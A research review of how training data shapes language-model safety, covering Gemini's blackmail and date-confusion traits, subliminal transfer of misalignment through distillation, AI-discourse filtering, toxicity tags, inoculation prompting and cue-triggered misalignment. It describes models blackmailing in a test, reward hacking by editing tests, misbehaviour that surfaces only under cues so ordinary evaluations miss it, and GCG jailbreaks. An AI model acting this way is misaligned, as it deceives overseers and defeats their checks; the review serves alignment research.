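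Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* reports that most of Gemini's safety-relevant traits seem to come from pretraining combined with supervised fine-tuning, not from reinforcement learning. Yet deleting the fine-tuning examples that show an unwanted trait is often a surprisingly poor way to remove it. Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (June 2026) gives seven possible reasons.

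Four of the explanations concern the answers that remain after filtering. Some answers may show the trait too mildly for a filter to detect. They may carry hidden signals from the *teacher*, the model that wrote them. They may lead the model to identify as Gemini, a character whose faults it already learned about in pretraining. Or they may fit a character with the trait better than one without it. Two more explanations concern the prompts. They may not cover the situation where the trait appears, so the model behaves there as it learned to in pretraining, or they may cause odd generalisation however good the answers are. The last explanation is that pretraining has fixed the trait so firmly that no fine-tuning data would remove it.

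To narrow down the possible causes, the researchers studied three traits of Gemini 3 Flash: it disputed that the year was 2026, resorted to blackmail in a contrived test, and expressed distress when a user repeatedly told it that it was wrong. They fine-tuned the pretrained model on 10,000 prompts from Olmo 3, an open model that lacks these traits, and varied only which model had written the answers. The date confusion and the blackmail persisted with answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not with Olmo's original answers, which came from two other models. The answers were therefore largely responsible for those two traits, which counts against the idea that pretraining had fixed them. Distress depended more on the prompts than on which model wrote the answers.

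The team then picked out the most relevant prompts. For date confusion, these were the 734 where either set of answers mentioned a date. For blackmail, they were the 540 where either set involved role-play.

| Answers to the small group of prompts | Answers to the other prompts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's | Olmo's | Trait appears |
| Olmo's | Gemini's | Trait disappears |
| None, prompts dropped | Gemini's | Trait remains |

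Replacing about 5 to 7 percent of the answers removed the trait, while deleting the same prompts had almost no effect. A likely reason is that after deletion, the model still generalises to those prompts from everything else the teacher wrote, whereas a replacement answer gives it something different to learn.

It can also be hard to know what to look for, as the blackmail result shows. Google DeepMind thinks Gemini blackmailed because it tended to role-play. If so, searching the training data for blackmail would have missed the cause. In another run, blackmail still increased when the team used Gemini's answers for only 89 prompts from a safety dataset, all of which Gemini or Olmo had refused, and Olmo's answers for the rest.

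The team calls these results preliminary and has not identified which property of the remaining data transmits the traits. Doubting the date is also a factual error, not misalignment. Olmo itself almost never detected the opportunity for blackmail, so its clean record on that test is weak evidence about its character.

### Harmless text from a misaligned teacher

Hidden signals are a less intuitive possibility, but other experiments have demonstrated them. In *subliminal learning*, a student model picks up a trait from text unrelated to that trait. Askin and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a model that liked owls generated number sequences, and a student trained on them came to prefer owls.

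Their own test used *on-policy distillation*, a method in which the student writes an answer and the teacher reports how probable it would have found each token. Training then reduces

E[Σ (log p_student − log p_teacher)],

the average gap between the two models' log-probabilities, summed over the tokens that the student wrote. The student never reads a word of the teacher's. The researchers first made the teacher misaligned by fine-tuning it on harmful answers to one kind of request. The student began as a copy of the same model before that fine-tuning.

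In one version, another model checked the student's answers and discarded the misaligned ones before they could affect training, which left 80 to 85 percent of the answers. The filter made almost no difference. After three rounds, the Llama student trained with the filter gave misaligned answers to 39.6 percent of test questions, compared with 39.3 percent without it. The figures were 37.6 and 36.8 percent for Qwen, and 33.8 and 34.4 percent for OLMo. The harmful influence came from the teacher's probabilities, which the filter did not change.

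The reverse was also true. Harmful answers had given a Llama student a misalignment rate of 75.3 percent, but the rate fell to 3.3 percent when a well-behaved teacher scored the same answers.

Ordinary fine-tuning on the misaligned teacher's written answers had a similar effect, even after a judge had removed the bad ones. Llama's rate of misaligned answers rose from 6.7 percent to 57.6 percent when the training answers covered a broad range of everyday requests, and to 25.6 percent when they were solutions to mathematics problems. The amount of misalignment transferred depended on the subject of the text, but some transferred with every subject the team tried.

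All of this evidence, including the forecasting work, concerns post-training data, so it may not apply to filtering web text before pretraining. Askin and colleagues gave the student and teacher the same starting point, whereas web text comes from millions of people and has no single teacher. A pretraining filter also acts before the model has formed any habits. The results are most relevant to synthetic text, which now makes up much of some pretraining sets. If a model with a bad habit wrote that text, checking each document for visible misconduct might not be enough, and the developer would do better to check the model that wrote it. The problem of gaps may also apply to pretraining, because a model that has read nothing about how AIs behave has to base its behaviour on something else, most likely what it has read about people.

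### What a model loses by not reading about AI

The main argument against removing AI discourse is that a model may need it to interpret its own behaviour. For example, a model may learn during reinforcement learning that it can pass a coding test by editing the test. Much of the writing about such behaviour explains that scoring systems often have flaws, that models exploit them, and that a model that does so has not necessarily become malicious. A filter would delete nearly all of this writing because it is about AI. It would leave the far larger body of writing about human cheating, much of which treats cheating as a sign of bad character. One critic of filtering therefore expects a filtered model to cheat less often at first, but to generalise worse once it does cheat and to be less able to correct itself.

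The chance of a bad outcome has two parts:

P(bad outcome) = P(model finds the cheat) × P(it generalises badly | it finds the cheat).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an unfiltered model finds the cheat 40 percent of the time and generalises badly in 10 percent of those cases, which is 4 percent of the time overall. A filter that halves the first rate to 20 percent but triples the second to 30 percent raises the overall rate to 6 percent. A test that measures only how often the model cheats would show a large improvement, although the overall risk had grown.

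The results on insecure code and inoculation prompting show that context affects how bad behaviour generalises. It is less clear that background reading can supply this context, because when Jose and Stastny used documents to excuse reward hacking, its effects got worse. Comparing filtered and unfiltered models under reinforcement learning that rewards cheating would test the argument directly. Tice and colleagues did not use reinforcement learning, so their results can't settle it.

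The team largely agreed with this criticism. It does not expect to recommend filtering AI discourse out of pretraining, even though filtering lowered misalignment on its test. Its main concern is that a filtered model would reason badly about AI. Such a model would be less useful for safety research and might give policymakers and the public poor advice about the risks. The team prefers to leave the information in and add good examples, or to train the assistant as a new character with no connection to the AIs described in its training data. In the paper, the team also suggests adding context to existing discussions of misalignment.

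### Removing knowledge and changing dispositions

Filtering has a much better record of keeping knowledge out of a model. O'Brien and colleagues tested their models on questions about biology relevant to weapons. Removing the flagged documents lowered the average score from about 40 to 30 percent (guessing would score about 25), and general knowledge hardly changed. The filtered models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of the missing material, while safeguards added after pretraining typically fail within a few hundred steps.

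The same kind of model gave a very different result when filtering was meant to change its behaviour. Tice and colleagues used the unfiltered model from that biology study as their baseline, and trained their filtered model on the same underlying web text with AI discourse removed. The filtered model was still far from reliably aligned, and a little fine-tuning on bad advice made it broadly misaligned.

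O'Brien and colleagues hypothesize that filters work better on knowledge than on dispositions. Knowledge of how to modify a virus is precise and appears in a small share of documents, so a filter can remove nearly all of it and the model can't easily reconstruct the rest. A disposition, such as a willingness to deceive or to go along with harmful requests, needs no specialist facts, so the model can learn it from almost any text about people. The hypothesis fits most of the evidence on both sides, and would also explain earlier findings that filtering out toxic text sometimes makes a model easier to manipulate.

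Adding text produced the opposite pattern. Documents about well-behaved AIs changed behaviour more than filtering did. But when the biology team added false documents about dangerous pathogens, it found no convincing benefit beyond filtering alone, and the documents often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that even false biology made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

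Detailed accounts of how developers monitor their models' reasoning are more like virology texts than fiction, because they are specific and appear in few documents. A filter therefore has a reasonable chance of keeping a model from learning them in training. But the models trained on filtered biology data could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt, and an agent with a search tool could look up a published monitoring method.

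## Harmful web text: deleting, keeping, tagging or rewriting it

Developers have filtered toxic writing out of web text since at least 2020, and researchers have tried deleting it, keeping it, tagging it and rewriting it. Their experiments measure toxicity, meaning how abusive a model's writing is, and the *attack success rate*, the share of harmful requests that a model complies with. Neither measures what an AI does in pursuit of its own aims.

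The numbers therefore don't apply to misaligned text, but the mechanisms might. If a model trained without abusive text is worse at refusing abusive requests, one trained without text about deceptive AI might be worse at resisting deception. A tag that keeps a model from imitating insults might also keep it from imitating a scheming AI.

### A marker before every sentence

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, looked for a way to let a model learn from offensive text without imitating it. They trained models of 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, on 3.32 billion tokens each. A classifier scored every sentence for toxicity, and the team put a "good" marker before the acceptable sentences and a "bad" marker before the rest. This is *conditional training*. It maximises

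log p(c₁, x₁, c₂, x₂, …, c_n, x_n),

where x₁ is the first sentence of a document, c₁ is its marker, and so on. When the model is in use, the developer supplies the good marker and blocks the model from producing the bad one.

Suppose that 40 of every 1,000 sentences are abusive, and that the classifier catches 36 of them and wrongly flags none. An ordinary model would imitate text that is 4 percent abusive. A model that starts from the good marker should imitate the 964 sentences that carried it, of which 4, or about 0.4 percent, are abusive. It would still have learned grammar and facts from the 36 flagged sentences.

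For comparison, the team trained a model on filtered data. They averaged the scores within each document, discarded documents whose average fell below a threshold, and trained on the remainder repeatedly until they had used the same number of tokens.

The ordinary model's samples had an average toxicity score of 0.0141, where 1 would mean that the classifier was certain every sample was toxic. Conditional training reduced this to 0.0011. The team also tested the methods on leaks of personal information and on breaches of a style guide for Python code. Filtering came first or second at reducing unwanted output in all three tasks, but in the personal information and Python style tasks it reduced general ability more than any other method did. The team measured general ability by how closely a model's predictions matched those of a much larger model. But on a test of writing working programs,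 filtering matched or beat conditional training.

Some of filtering's disadvantage may come from how the team applied it. The filter removed whole documents, while the markers applied to single sentences, so the filter also discarded acceptable sentences that were in the same documents as harmful ones.

The markers worked better when they were used from the start. Korbak and colleagues also trained models without markers at first, adding them only for the second half or the last tenth of training. On leaks of personal information, where lower scores are better, the models scored 0.0013 with markers throughout, 0.0018 with markers in the second half and 0.0023 with markers in the last tenth. The team then had another model search for prompts that produced bad output. The model trained with markers throughout resisted these prompts much better than those with late markers, though its scores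 were still rising after ten rounds of attack.

The researchers always supplied the good marker when they measured toxicity, so the results don't show how the model writes without a marker, which is where a sceptic about labels would expect trouble. The computing needed to label the data is a smaller objection, because the classifier can be far smaller than the model being trained. Korbak and colleagues also cite Google's PaLM 2, whose developers got good results on toxicity with markers in only a fraction of the data.

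### Adding toxic text on purpose

Conditional training keeps harmful text mainly so that the model can learn about language from it. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that the model also learns what toxicity is, and that this makes toxicity easier to remove later.

Their argument relies on the idea that a model represents a concept as a direction in its internal activity. A model has more concepts than dimensions, so some directions have to overlap. The researchers define a concept's *entanglement* as its largest overlap with any other concept:

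E_i = max |v_i · v_j| over all j ≠ i,

where v_i is the direction for concept i, scaled to length 1. An entanglement of 0 means that the concept is independent of all the others, and 1 means that it lies along the same line as another.

Entanglement matters for *steering*, which shifts a model's internal activity away from an unwanted concept as it writes. If the directions for toxicity and an unrelated concept overlap by 0.8, a push of 10 units against toxicity also moves the unrelated concept by 8 units. The model becomes more polite but may also get worse at discussing other things.

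The team first tested the idea on a toy model with four dimensions. Its training data came from three repeating patterns with four states each, which gave it 12 features to represent. Even in the best possible arrangement, some features must overlap by at least

√((12 − 4) / ((12 − 1) × 4)) ≈ 0.43.

Features that appeared often had an entanglement of about 0.8. When one pattern was rare, its features were more entangled than the rest, and adding examples of it reduced their entanglement towards that level. So rarity alone can make features more entangled, at least in a very small model.

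Li and colleagues then trained versions of Olmo-1B, a model with about a billion parameters. Every version had the same 20 billion tokens of filtered web text. They added different amounts of posts from 4chan, an online forum notorious for abuse, so that the posts made up between 0 and 25 percent of the data. They trained two models on each mix.

More toxic text made the models better at recognising toxicity. The researchers trained simple classifiers on the activity of each *attention head*, a small component of the model, to tell toxic from harmless statements. The classifiers were only about one percentage point more accurate on average in the model trained with 25 percent 4chan data than in the one trained with none. But the 4chan model had more heads with very high accuracy, and steering is applied to the most accurate heads.

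The next table compares the clean model with the one whose data was 10 percent toxic. The first two columns are toxicity scores from 0 to 100 on two standard sets of prompts. The last measures how badly the model predicts ordinary web text, so lower is better in every column.

| Treatment | ToxiGen, clean / 10% toxic | Real Toxicity Prompts, clean / 10% toxic | Prediction penalty, clean / 10% toxic |
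|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 / 49.5 | 31.2 / 46.1 | 2.60 / 2.62 |
| Prompt asking for respectful output | 32.1 / 29.1 | 31.0 / 24.8 | 2.62 / 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 / 16.3 | 24.8 / 20.1 | 2.63 / 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 / 8.2 | 20.4 / 14.3 | 2.72 / 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 / 2.6 | 13.3 / 7.1 | 2.88 / 3.23 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 / 37.6 | 28.0 / 25.8 | 2.68 / 2.71 |
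| Preference training | 38.9 / 27.5 | 29.7 / 13.0 | 2.71 / 2.73 |

Toxic text made the model more toxic when no treatment was applied, but with every treatment, the model trained on toxic text was less toxic than the one trained without it. This advantage was greatest at about 10 percent toxic data and shrank beyond that.

The size of the benefit depends on the treatment. Supervised fine-tuning gained only about two points from the toxic data, while preference training gained 11 on one set of prompts and 17 on the other. The benefit also appears large with medium and strong steering, but these did more damage to the model trained on toxic text. It is fairer to compare medium steering of that model with strong steering of the clean one, because the penalties are almost equal (2.85 and 2.88). The model trained on toxic text then does much better on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly worse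 on Real Toxicity Prompts (14.3 against 13.3). The results for preference training and weak steering are better evidence because the penalties are close and the toxic data helped on both sets of prompts.

The evidence on harmful requests is weaker. The team attacked the models with GCG, an automated method that searches for a string of characters to add to a request so that the model complies. Without steering, the attack worked 80 percent of the time on the clean model and 82 percent on the other model. With strong steering, it worked 46 percent of the time on the clean model and 38.5 percent on the other. The gap between the steered models is 15 requests out of 200, which could be due to chance.

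Tice and colleagues drew on this work to explain why their model, which was trained on misaligned documents throughout, improved after post-training. The parallel is loose, because the treatments in this work targeted the behaviour that its tests measured.

### Rewriting, refusals and moral education

A developer can replace harmful text with something more instructive instead of keeping or deleting it. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) built a training set this way in *Safety Pretraining*, using models with 1.7 billion parameters.

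The team first scored web text from 0 to 5. A score of 0 meant the text suited any audience, including children. Mild swearing scored 1, stereotypes or a brief mention of self-harm scored 3, and hate speech or instructions for crimes scored 5. Two classifiers scored each text, and the team used the higher score to miss as little harmful text as possible. Together, the classifiers tended to flag harmless text. Some of the models the team rejected were much worse at this. One gave a 4 to an article about a student's robotic sunglasses because of "potential radiation exposure", and another gave a 3 to a page of Christmas worksheets for "illegal activity".

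The team had Llama 3.1 8B rewrite text with scores of 1 to 3 to explain why the subject was sensitive. The new versions were textbook chapters, podcasts, talks and conversations between a parent and child. The instructions required every sentence to be safe even when read alone. Early instructions had produced bland summaries that left out important details.

One published example is a rewritten caption for a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. The original caption gives the place and date and says that such postcards were popular souvenirs. In the rewrite, a child asks about a postcard "from a long time ago" that shows people hanging from trees, and a parent explains that lynching was connected to racism. The explanation is useful, but the opening omits the place and date and adds trees, which the caption never mentioned. Small changes like these could add up over 100 billion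 tokens of rewritten text.

Text that scored 4 or 5 was too harmful to rewrite in this way. The team used it to create conversations in which a user makes a harmful request and an assistant politely refuses and explains why. They then turned these conversations into articles, which they call moral education, about the ethical point involved.

Every model then had the same post-training, which included examples of refusing harmful requests. Afterwards they all refused most harmful requests, so they scored nearly the same on the usual safety tests. The differences appeared after benign fine-tuning on school mathematics problems. The table gives the attack success rate after that step, along with the average score on nine tests of general ability.

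| Training data | Attack success rate | General ability |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered web text | 38.8% | 42.8% |
| Only text with a score of 0 | 43.8% | 42.7% |
| The same, plus rewritten text | 33.6% | 43.5% |
| The same, plus refusals | 25.1% | Not reported |
| The same, plus moral education | 20.0% | 42.9% |

The model trained only on safe text complied with more harmful requests than the model trained on all the text. Maini and colleagues think this is because the safe text contained no unsafe patterns, so the model could not learn how to respond to them.

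Adding rewritten text then lowered the rate by 10.2 points compared with safe text alone, adding refusals lowered it by a further 8.5, and adding moral education by a further 5.1. Moral education therefore brought the smallest gain, although the team describes it as the largest. The order might matter too, since moral education was added last, when the rate was already lower.

*Detoxification for LLM* (2026) describes a plainer form of rewriting, which removes toxic language from a training corpus while trying to preserve its meaning. Models trained on the rewritten text were much less toxic, but their writing was slightly worse. The experiment did not test whether removing toxic language also makes a model worse at refusing.

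### Why safe text alone might do worse

The rise from 38.8 to 43.8 percent is the most direct evidence in these experiments for the claim that a model handles bad behaviour worse if it has never read about it, but there are other possible explanations for the rise.

Limiting the data to text with a score of 0 removes much more than harmful writing. A text could score 1 for a passing mention of a stressful topic, or 2 for mild medical, legal or financial advice or a brief reference to political or religious beliefs. The model trained only on safe text therefore trained on less text about many ordinary adult subjects, and people often make harmful requests about those subjects. It may have refused less reliably because it understood the requests less well, whether or not it had seen harmful text. However, the score on a trivia test was 35.2 percent with all the web text and 34.6 percent with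 only the safe text, which is evidence against a large loss of this kind.

It is also hard to tell what caused the improvements. A language model wrote all the added text, often in the tidy style of a textbook or an assistant, and the team trained no comparison model on the same amount of such text about harmless subjects. The team also didn't train a model on the unaltered web text plus refusals and moral education, so it is unclear whether removing the original harmful text helped at all. Tice and colleagues made this kind of comparison for AI discourse and found that adding good examples accounted for nearly all of the improvement.

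Another reason for caution is that the models in all these experiments are small, with fewer than 2 billion parameters. Maini and colleagues' models scored between 27 and 29 percent on a broad multiple-choice exam where guessing would score 25. A small model may need many examples of abuse to learn the concept clearly. A frontier model could perhaps learn it equally well from the small amount that any filter misses, which would reduce both the harm from filtering and the benefit of adding toxic text.

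The effects of filtering also depend on the type of material. O'Brien and colleagues filtered out dangerous biology without making their models noticeably worse at anything else. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) suggests why removing a field of knowledge might differ from removing toxicity. A model with no medical training only has to detect unfamiliar words to refuse medical questions, but it has to recognise abuse from how familiar words are combined, because the words in an insult also appear in harmless sentences. In the paper's experiments, filtering out individual medical tokens made it easier to train the model to refuse medical questions, but filtering out whole documents made it harder.

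Misaligned text also consists of ordinary words, so by this reasoning a filtered model couldn't rely on unfamiliarity to recognise the behaviour.

### Harmfulness tags

Maini and colleagues also marked harmful text that they left in the training data. They inserted a *harmfulness tag*, a special token meaning "potentially unsafe content", at random places in each harmful passage and never in safe text. The tags made up 5 percent of each passage's length, which worked better than 3 or 10 percent. During post-training, the team included a small number of tagged examples to preserve the model's association between the tag and unsafe content.

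Korbak and colleagues used their good marker to instruct the model to write acceptable text, whereas the harmfulness tag helps developers detect harmful text. A model trained on tagged text learns to give the tag a high probability when the surrounding text is harmful, and a developer can read that probability while the model writes.

Safe Beam Search is the decoding method that does this. Ordinary *beam search* develops several drafts of an answer side by side and keeps the most probable ones at each step. Safe Beam Search first discards the half of the drafts in which the tag is most likely to be the next token, then keeps the most probable of the rest. The table gives an invented example in which the request is to break into a neighbour's wireless network and the search keeps two drafts at each step.

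| Draft so far | Probability of the draft | Probability that a tag comes next | Ordinary search | Safe search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "First, download a" | 40% | 30% | Keep | Discard |
| "You will need" | 25% | 22% | Keep | Discard |
| "I can't help with" | 20% | 2% | Discard | Keep |
| "Have you asked your neighbour" | 15% | 1% | Discard | Keep |

The rule compares drafts only with each other, so it always discards half of them. It keeps the less harmful half even when every draft is harmful, and it may discard the best answer when all of them are harmless.

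Attacks succeeded 8.4 percent of the time after benign fine-tuning when the team combined the rewritten text, refusals, moral education, tags and Safe Beam Search, compared with 38.8 percent for the model trained on unaltered web text. When the team introduced the tag only during fine-tuning, after standard pretraining, the rate was about 30 percent. They conclude that a model has to learn the tag in pretraining for its effect to last.

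The comparison does not fully support that conclusion. The model with the rate of about 8 percent appears to have been trained on the full set of improved data as well as the tags, while the other had standard pretraining. Since the improved data had already lowered the rate from 38.8 to 20.0 percent without tags, it probably accounts for much of the gap. A cleaner test would train two models on the same improved data and introduce the tags early in one and late in the other.

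The lower rate also depends on the developer controlling how the model writes its answers. Anyone who runs an open model on their own computer can switch to ordinary sampling. The safety data still helps in that case. Before any post-training, the model trained with standard data completed 44 percent of harmful prompts, compared with 11 percent for the model trained with the safety data.

### When to start

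In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), much of the same team tested whether these interventions should begin at the start of training. A model might benefit from seeing only safe text at first, as children usually learn to read and count before they learn about violence. The team trained models of 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. One model had the rewritten text and refusals from the start (0 percent). The others began with safe text only, and the team added the rewritten text and refusals after 20 or 60 percent of training, or never. They trained one set of models with harmfulness tags and another without. The table shows which start gave the safest model in each test.

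| Test | Ordinary sampling | Safe Beam Search |
|---|---|---|
| Straight after pretraining | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After post-training | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After fine-tuning on mathematics | 0% or 20% | 0% |
| Under GCG attack | No clear difference | 20% or 60% |

The third row differs from the paper's abstract, where the researchers recommend starting after 20 to 60 percent of training for ordinary sampling and add that the benefits are clearest after benign fine-tuning. But their detailed results after such fine-tuning favour an earlier start. The caption to the results and the paper's conclusion both give 0 or 20 percent, and the main text gives roughly 20 percent. Starting after 60 percent did well only before the fine-tuning. A developer who expects customers to fine-tune the model has little reason to wait beyond 20 percent, the choice that agrees with all of these statements.

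With Safe Beam Search, the results mostly favour starting immediately. This makes sense because the method depends on how well the model has learned to predict the tag, and an early start gives it more practice. The exception is the GCG attack, against which a delayed start was much more robust, a result Sam and colleagues call surprising.

The model trained only on safe text was the least safe of the four immediately after pretraining. This agrees with the earlier result from Maini and colleagues but does not independently confirm it, because the two studies share most of their researchers, their data and their scoring system. In both studies, the safe text also lacked some subjects. This model answered 6.0 percent of trivia questions correctly, compared with 12.7 percent for the model given rewritten text from the start. The gap suggests that the rewritten text supplied facts as well as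 moral guidance.

These models also differ in how much enriched data they trained on. The model that started at 0 percent trained on it for all 600 billion tokens, and the one that started at 60 percent for only 240 billion. A model with a late start might do worse after fine-tuning simply because it trained on fewer refusals. To separate the effect of timing from that of amount, researchers would have to give every model the same number of rewritten and refusal tokens and pack them more densely into the later schedules.

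The researchers also tested how well a simple classifier could separate safe from harmful text using the models' internal activity. It worked best when the treatment began at the start of training, especially with tags. That fits the account by Li and colleagues, in which exposure to harmful text gives a model a clearer internal representation of harm. Yet with ordinary sampling, the models with the clearest separation were not the safest straight after pretraining. A clear representation of harm seems to help mainly when a method such as steering or Safe Beam Search uses it.

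### From harmful requests to an AI's own conduct

To refuse a harmful request, a model has to recognise the harm in what another person has written. These experiments are therefore most relevant to the claim that ignorance makes a model worse at handling misbehaviour, and less relevant to how often a model misbehaves when nobody asks it to.

Tice and colleagues made the nearest comparison for that second question. On their main test, deleting AI discourse brought no penalty like the one Maini and colleagues found for safe text. One possible reason is that the filtered training data still covered human deceit and betrayal, whereas the scoring system for safe text removed unpleasant subjects of every kind.

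Tagging would also be harder for misaligned text. Korbak and colleagues placed their markers by classifying single sentences, which is usually enough to recognise an insult, but deception often depends on facts outside the sentence. "All the tests passed" is a lie if some of them failed, and a classifier that sees only that report can't tell whether they did. Tagging misaligned AI behaviour with a special token therefore requires records that include what the AI did.

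Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Safe Data* that filtering or rewriting harmful text would not be enough, because models can combine harmless knowledge and skills into unsafe behaviour. They instead insert short comments on safety at regular intervals between the sentences of ordinary training text, so that the model practises judging what it has just read. With 1.7-billion-parameter models, this made harmful text easier for the model to classify and substantially reduced the success of prompt-based and fine-tuning attacks. It also prevented unsafe behaviour better than filtering or rewriting did in an artificial medical world that the team built to control exactly what a model learns.

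This approach may suit misaligned text better than a sentence-by-sentence tag, because each comment can be based on all the text before it. But the team tested it on the same kinds of attack as the other experiments. A test of an AI's own conduct would need comments on what an assistant had done over a long task, followed by a task in which the AI could gain something by cheating.

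## Keeping misaligned examples under a label or a prompt

Sometimes a developer can't remove every misaligned example, or doesn't want to lose what else the examples teach. A model may learn Python well from a set of solved programming problems even if some solutions cheat. The developer can keep such examples and attach a marker to them, such as a special token or an instruction in the prompt. The model should then learn to behave badly only when the marker is present, and the developer leaves the marker out when the model is in use. Conditional training and harmfulness tags apply this idea to harmful web text. Since 2025, researchers have also applied it to examples that show the assistant itself doing something wrong and that cause emergent misalignment.

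### How behaviour leaks past a marker

Suppose a model misbehaves 1 percent of the time. Training on marked bad examples then adds 3 percentage points as a general habit and 36 points that depend on the marker. With these invented numbers,

P(bad act | marker) = 1% + 3% + 36% = 40%

P(bad act | no marker) = 1% + 3% = 4%

Without the marker, the same examples might have raised the model's rate of misbehavior by all 39 points everywhere, to 40 percent. In that case, the marker cut the rate in ordinary use from 40 to 4 percent, but that is still four times the rate before the model trained on the bad examples.

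If every bad example carries the marker, those examples alone don't determine how much of the increase in bad behaviour is general and how much depends on the marker. A model can predict them equally well by always behaving badly or by doing so only after the marker. Adding good examples without the marker helps confine the bad behaviour to marked text, because a model that always behaved badly would predict the good examples worse.

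A prompt that resembles the marker might also bring back part of the behaviour. If it had half the marker's effect, the rate would be 1 + 3 + 18 = 22 percent. A developer who tested the model only with ordinary prompts would still measure 4 percent.

### Requesting the bad behaviour in training

*Inoculation prompting* uses a plain instruction to behave badly as the marker. The instruction goes in the training prompt, and the bad answer stays unchanged. Two groups tested the method in October 2025, in papers with the same main title.

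Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, began with a harmless case, fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on school mathematics problems answered in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompt didn't mention either habit, the model carried both over to general conversation. When the prompt said "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but often still used capitals. When the prompt was about capitals instead, the model later dropped the capitals but often still answered in Spanish. The Spanish instruction also weakened the model's habit of using capitals.

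The team's explanation is that the instruction makes the Spanish unsurprising, so training has less reason to change the model. This is easiest to see if the model only has to choose between Spanish and English. With a penalty of −log p, one Spanish example pushes up the model's log-odds of answering in Spanish with a strength of

1 − p,

where p is the probability that the model already gave to Spanish. Without the instruction, p might be 0.01 and the push 0.99. With it, p might be 0.95 and the push only 0.05. The capitals are as surprising as before, so the model still learns them.

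If this is right, only instructions that lead the model to expect the behaviour should work, and that is mostly what the team found. A meaningless string and a prompt that mentioned writing code but not its flaws both failed to protect a model from the effects of insecure code. The researchers also taught a small model that an assistant called Bob speaks Spanish and that one called Alice writes in capitals. "You are Bob" then worked against Spanish about as well as the direct instruction, but "You are Alice" was less effective against capitals.

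Tan and colleagues then tested three datasets that cause emergent misalignment. One contained insecure code, another reward hacking, and the third harmless but odd artistic tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts almost eliminated the broad misbehaviour for all three. The models still learned the narrow habit in their training data. For example, the one trained on insecure code still wrote insecure code. A developer who also wanted to prevent the narrow habit would need a different instruction.

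In the other study, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained small models on four kinds of flawed data:

- programs that pass the visible test and fail on other inputs
- restaurant reviews in which any mention of ambience gives away the score
- mathematics conversations in which the assistant always agrees with the user
- persuasive but abusive replies from Reddit

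With a suitable instruction, the models picked up less of the flaw in all four cases and kept most of the useful skill. In the programming case, every training example was a cheat, yet with two of the four instructions the model solved more problems correctly than it had before training. It was a base model that hadn't been trained to follow instructions, and it probably gained from learning the format. The result doesn't show that training on inoculated cheats works as well as training on honest solutions.

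The wording of the instruction matters a great deal. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced the model's habit of agreeing with users, but lost much of its effect when the team changed "Behave" to "Respond". The team suggests choosing the instruction that draws out the most bad behaviour before training. In four of five cases, the correlation between how much bad behaviour an instruction drew out and how well it worked was between 0.57 and 0.90. The rule failed in the fifth case, where none of the instructions made the base model cheat.

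A developer may not know which examples are bad, so it matters whether adding the instruction to good ones does harm. Wichers and colleagues found no significant loss on the tasks themselves when they added it to clean data, but training on clean Reddit replies this way made a model worse at following instructions in general.

### Inoculation in Anthropic's reinforcement learning

Both studies used supervised fine-tuning, but the most important practical result comes from reinforcement learning. At Anthropic, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues studied models that learned to reward hack in production training environments and became more broadly misaligned. Inoculation prompting reduced this emergent misalignment by 75 to 90 percent, according to the summary in *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic has since begun using the method to train Claude.

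The 75 to 90 percent reduction is relative to models that learned to cheat without the instruction. If those models misbehaved 20 percent of the time, the inoculated models would still misbehave 2 to 5 percent of the time. The figure doesn't show whether the inoculated models behaved as well as models that never learned to cheat.

How the instruction was used in training also mattered. In the successful version, the model wrote its attempts with the instruction already in the prompt. MacDiarmid and colleagues also tried adding an instruction to finished attempts that the model had written without it, then fine-tuning the model on them. This left the model misaligned, especially in agent tasks.

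They saw a similar gap when they tried to remove the misalignment with ordinary safety training. Training on chat-like prompts removed it in tests that resembled a chat, but up to 70 percent of the original effect remained in some agent tests.

### Diluting bad examples with good ones

Dubiński and colleagues looked for more gaps of this kind. They use the term *conditional misalignment* for misbehaviour that appears only when a prompt resembles the bad training examples. Their basic test used eight open-ended questions from the original work on emergent misalignment, such as "How do I make a quick buck?" They asked each question with and without a cue from the training data, and another model judged the answers.

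One of their datasets mixed normal recipes with poisonous fish recipes, such as baked cod with crushed oleander leaves. GPT-4o, fine-tuned on a mix with 20 percent poisonous recipes, gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions. But when the user was bored on a fishing trip, 8.7 percent of answers were misaligned. The rate was 4.3 percent when the user wanted to make a quick buck in the maritime industry, and 1.4 percent when the question was about guests for a seafood dinner. The model's score on a standard truthfulness test did not fall, so that test would not have revealed the problem.

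The effect was less completely hidden in GPT-4.1. The paper's main text reports no misaligned answers to ordinary questions with any mix of recipes, but its appendix shows some from GPT-4.1 even when only 10 percent of the recipes were poisonous.

The researchers then mixed insecure code with helpful conversations on unrelated subjects. As a cue, they used a system prompt with instructions to fill in a template and answer as a Python string.

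| Share of insecure code | GPT-4o, no cue | GPT-4o, coding cue | GPT-4.1, no cue | GPT-4.1, coding cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Below 0.4% | 22.3% | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% | Below 0.4% | 25.0% | Below 2.1% | 43.3% |

A small amount of good data was enough to make the models look safe. When 90 percent of the examples were insecure code and the rest were ordinary conversations, GPT-4o almost never gave a misaligned answer without the cue. But cutting the insecure code to 20 percent lowered its rate of misaligned answers with the cue by less than three percentage points. Even 5 percent insecure code left some misalignment under the cue, while GPT-4o without this fine-tuning showed none.

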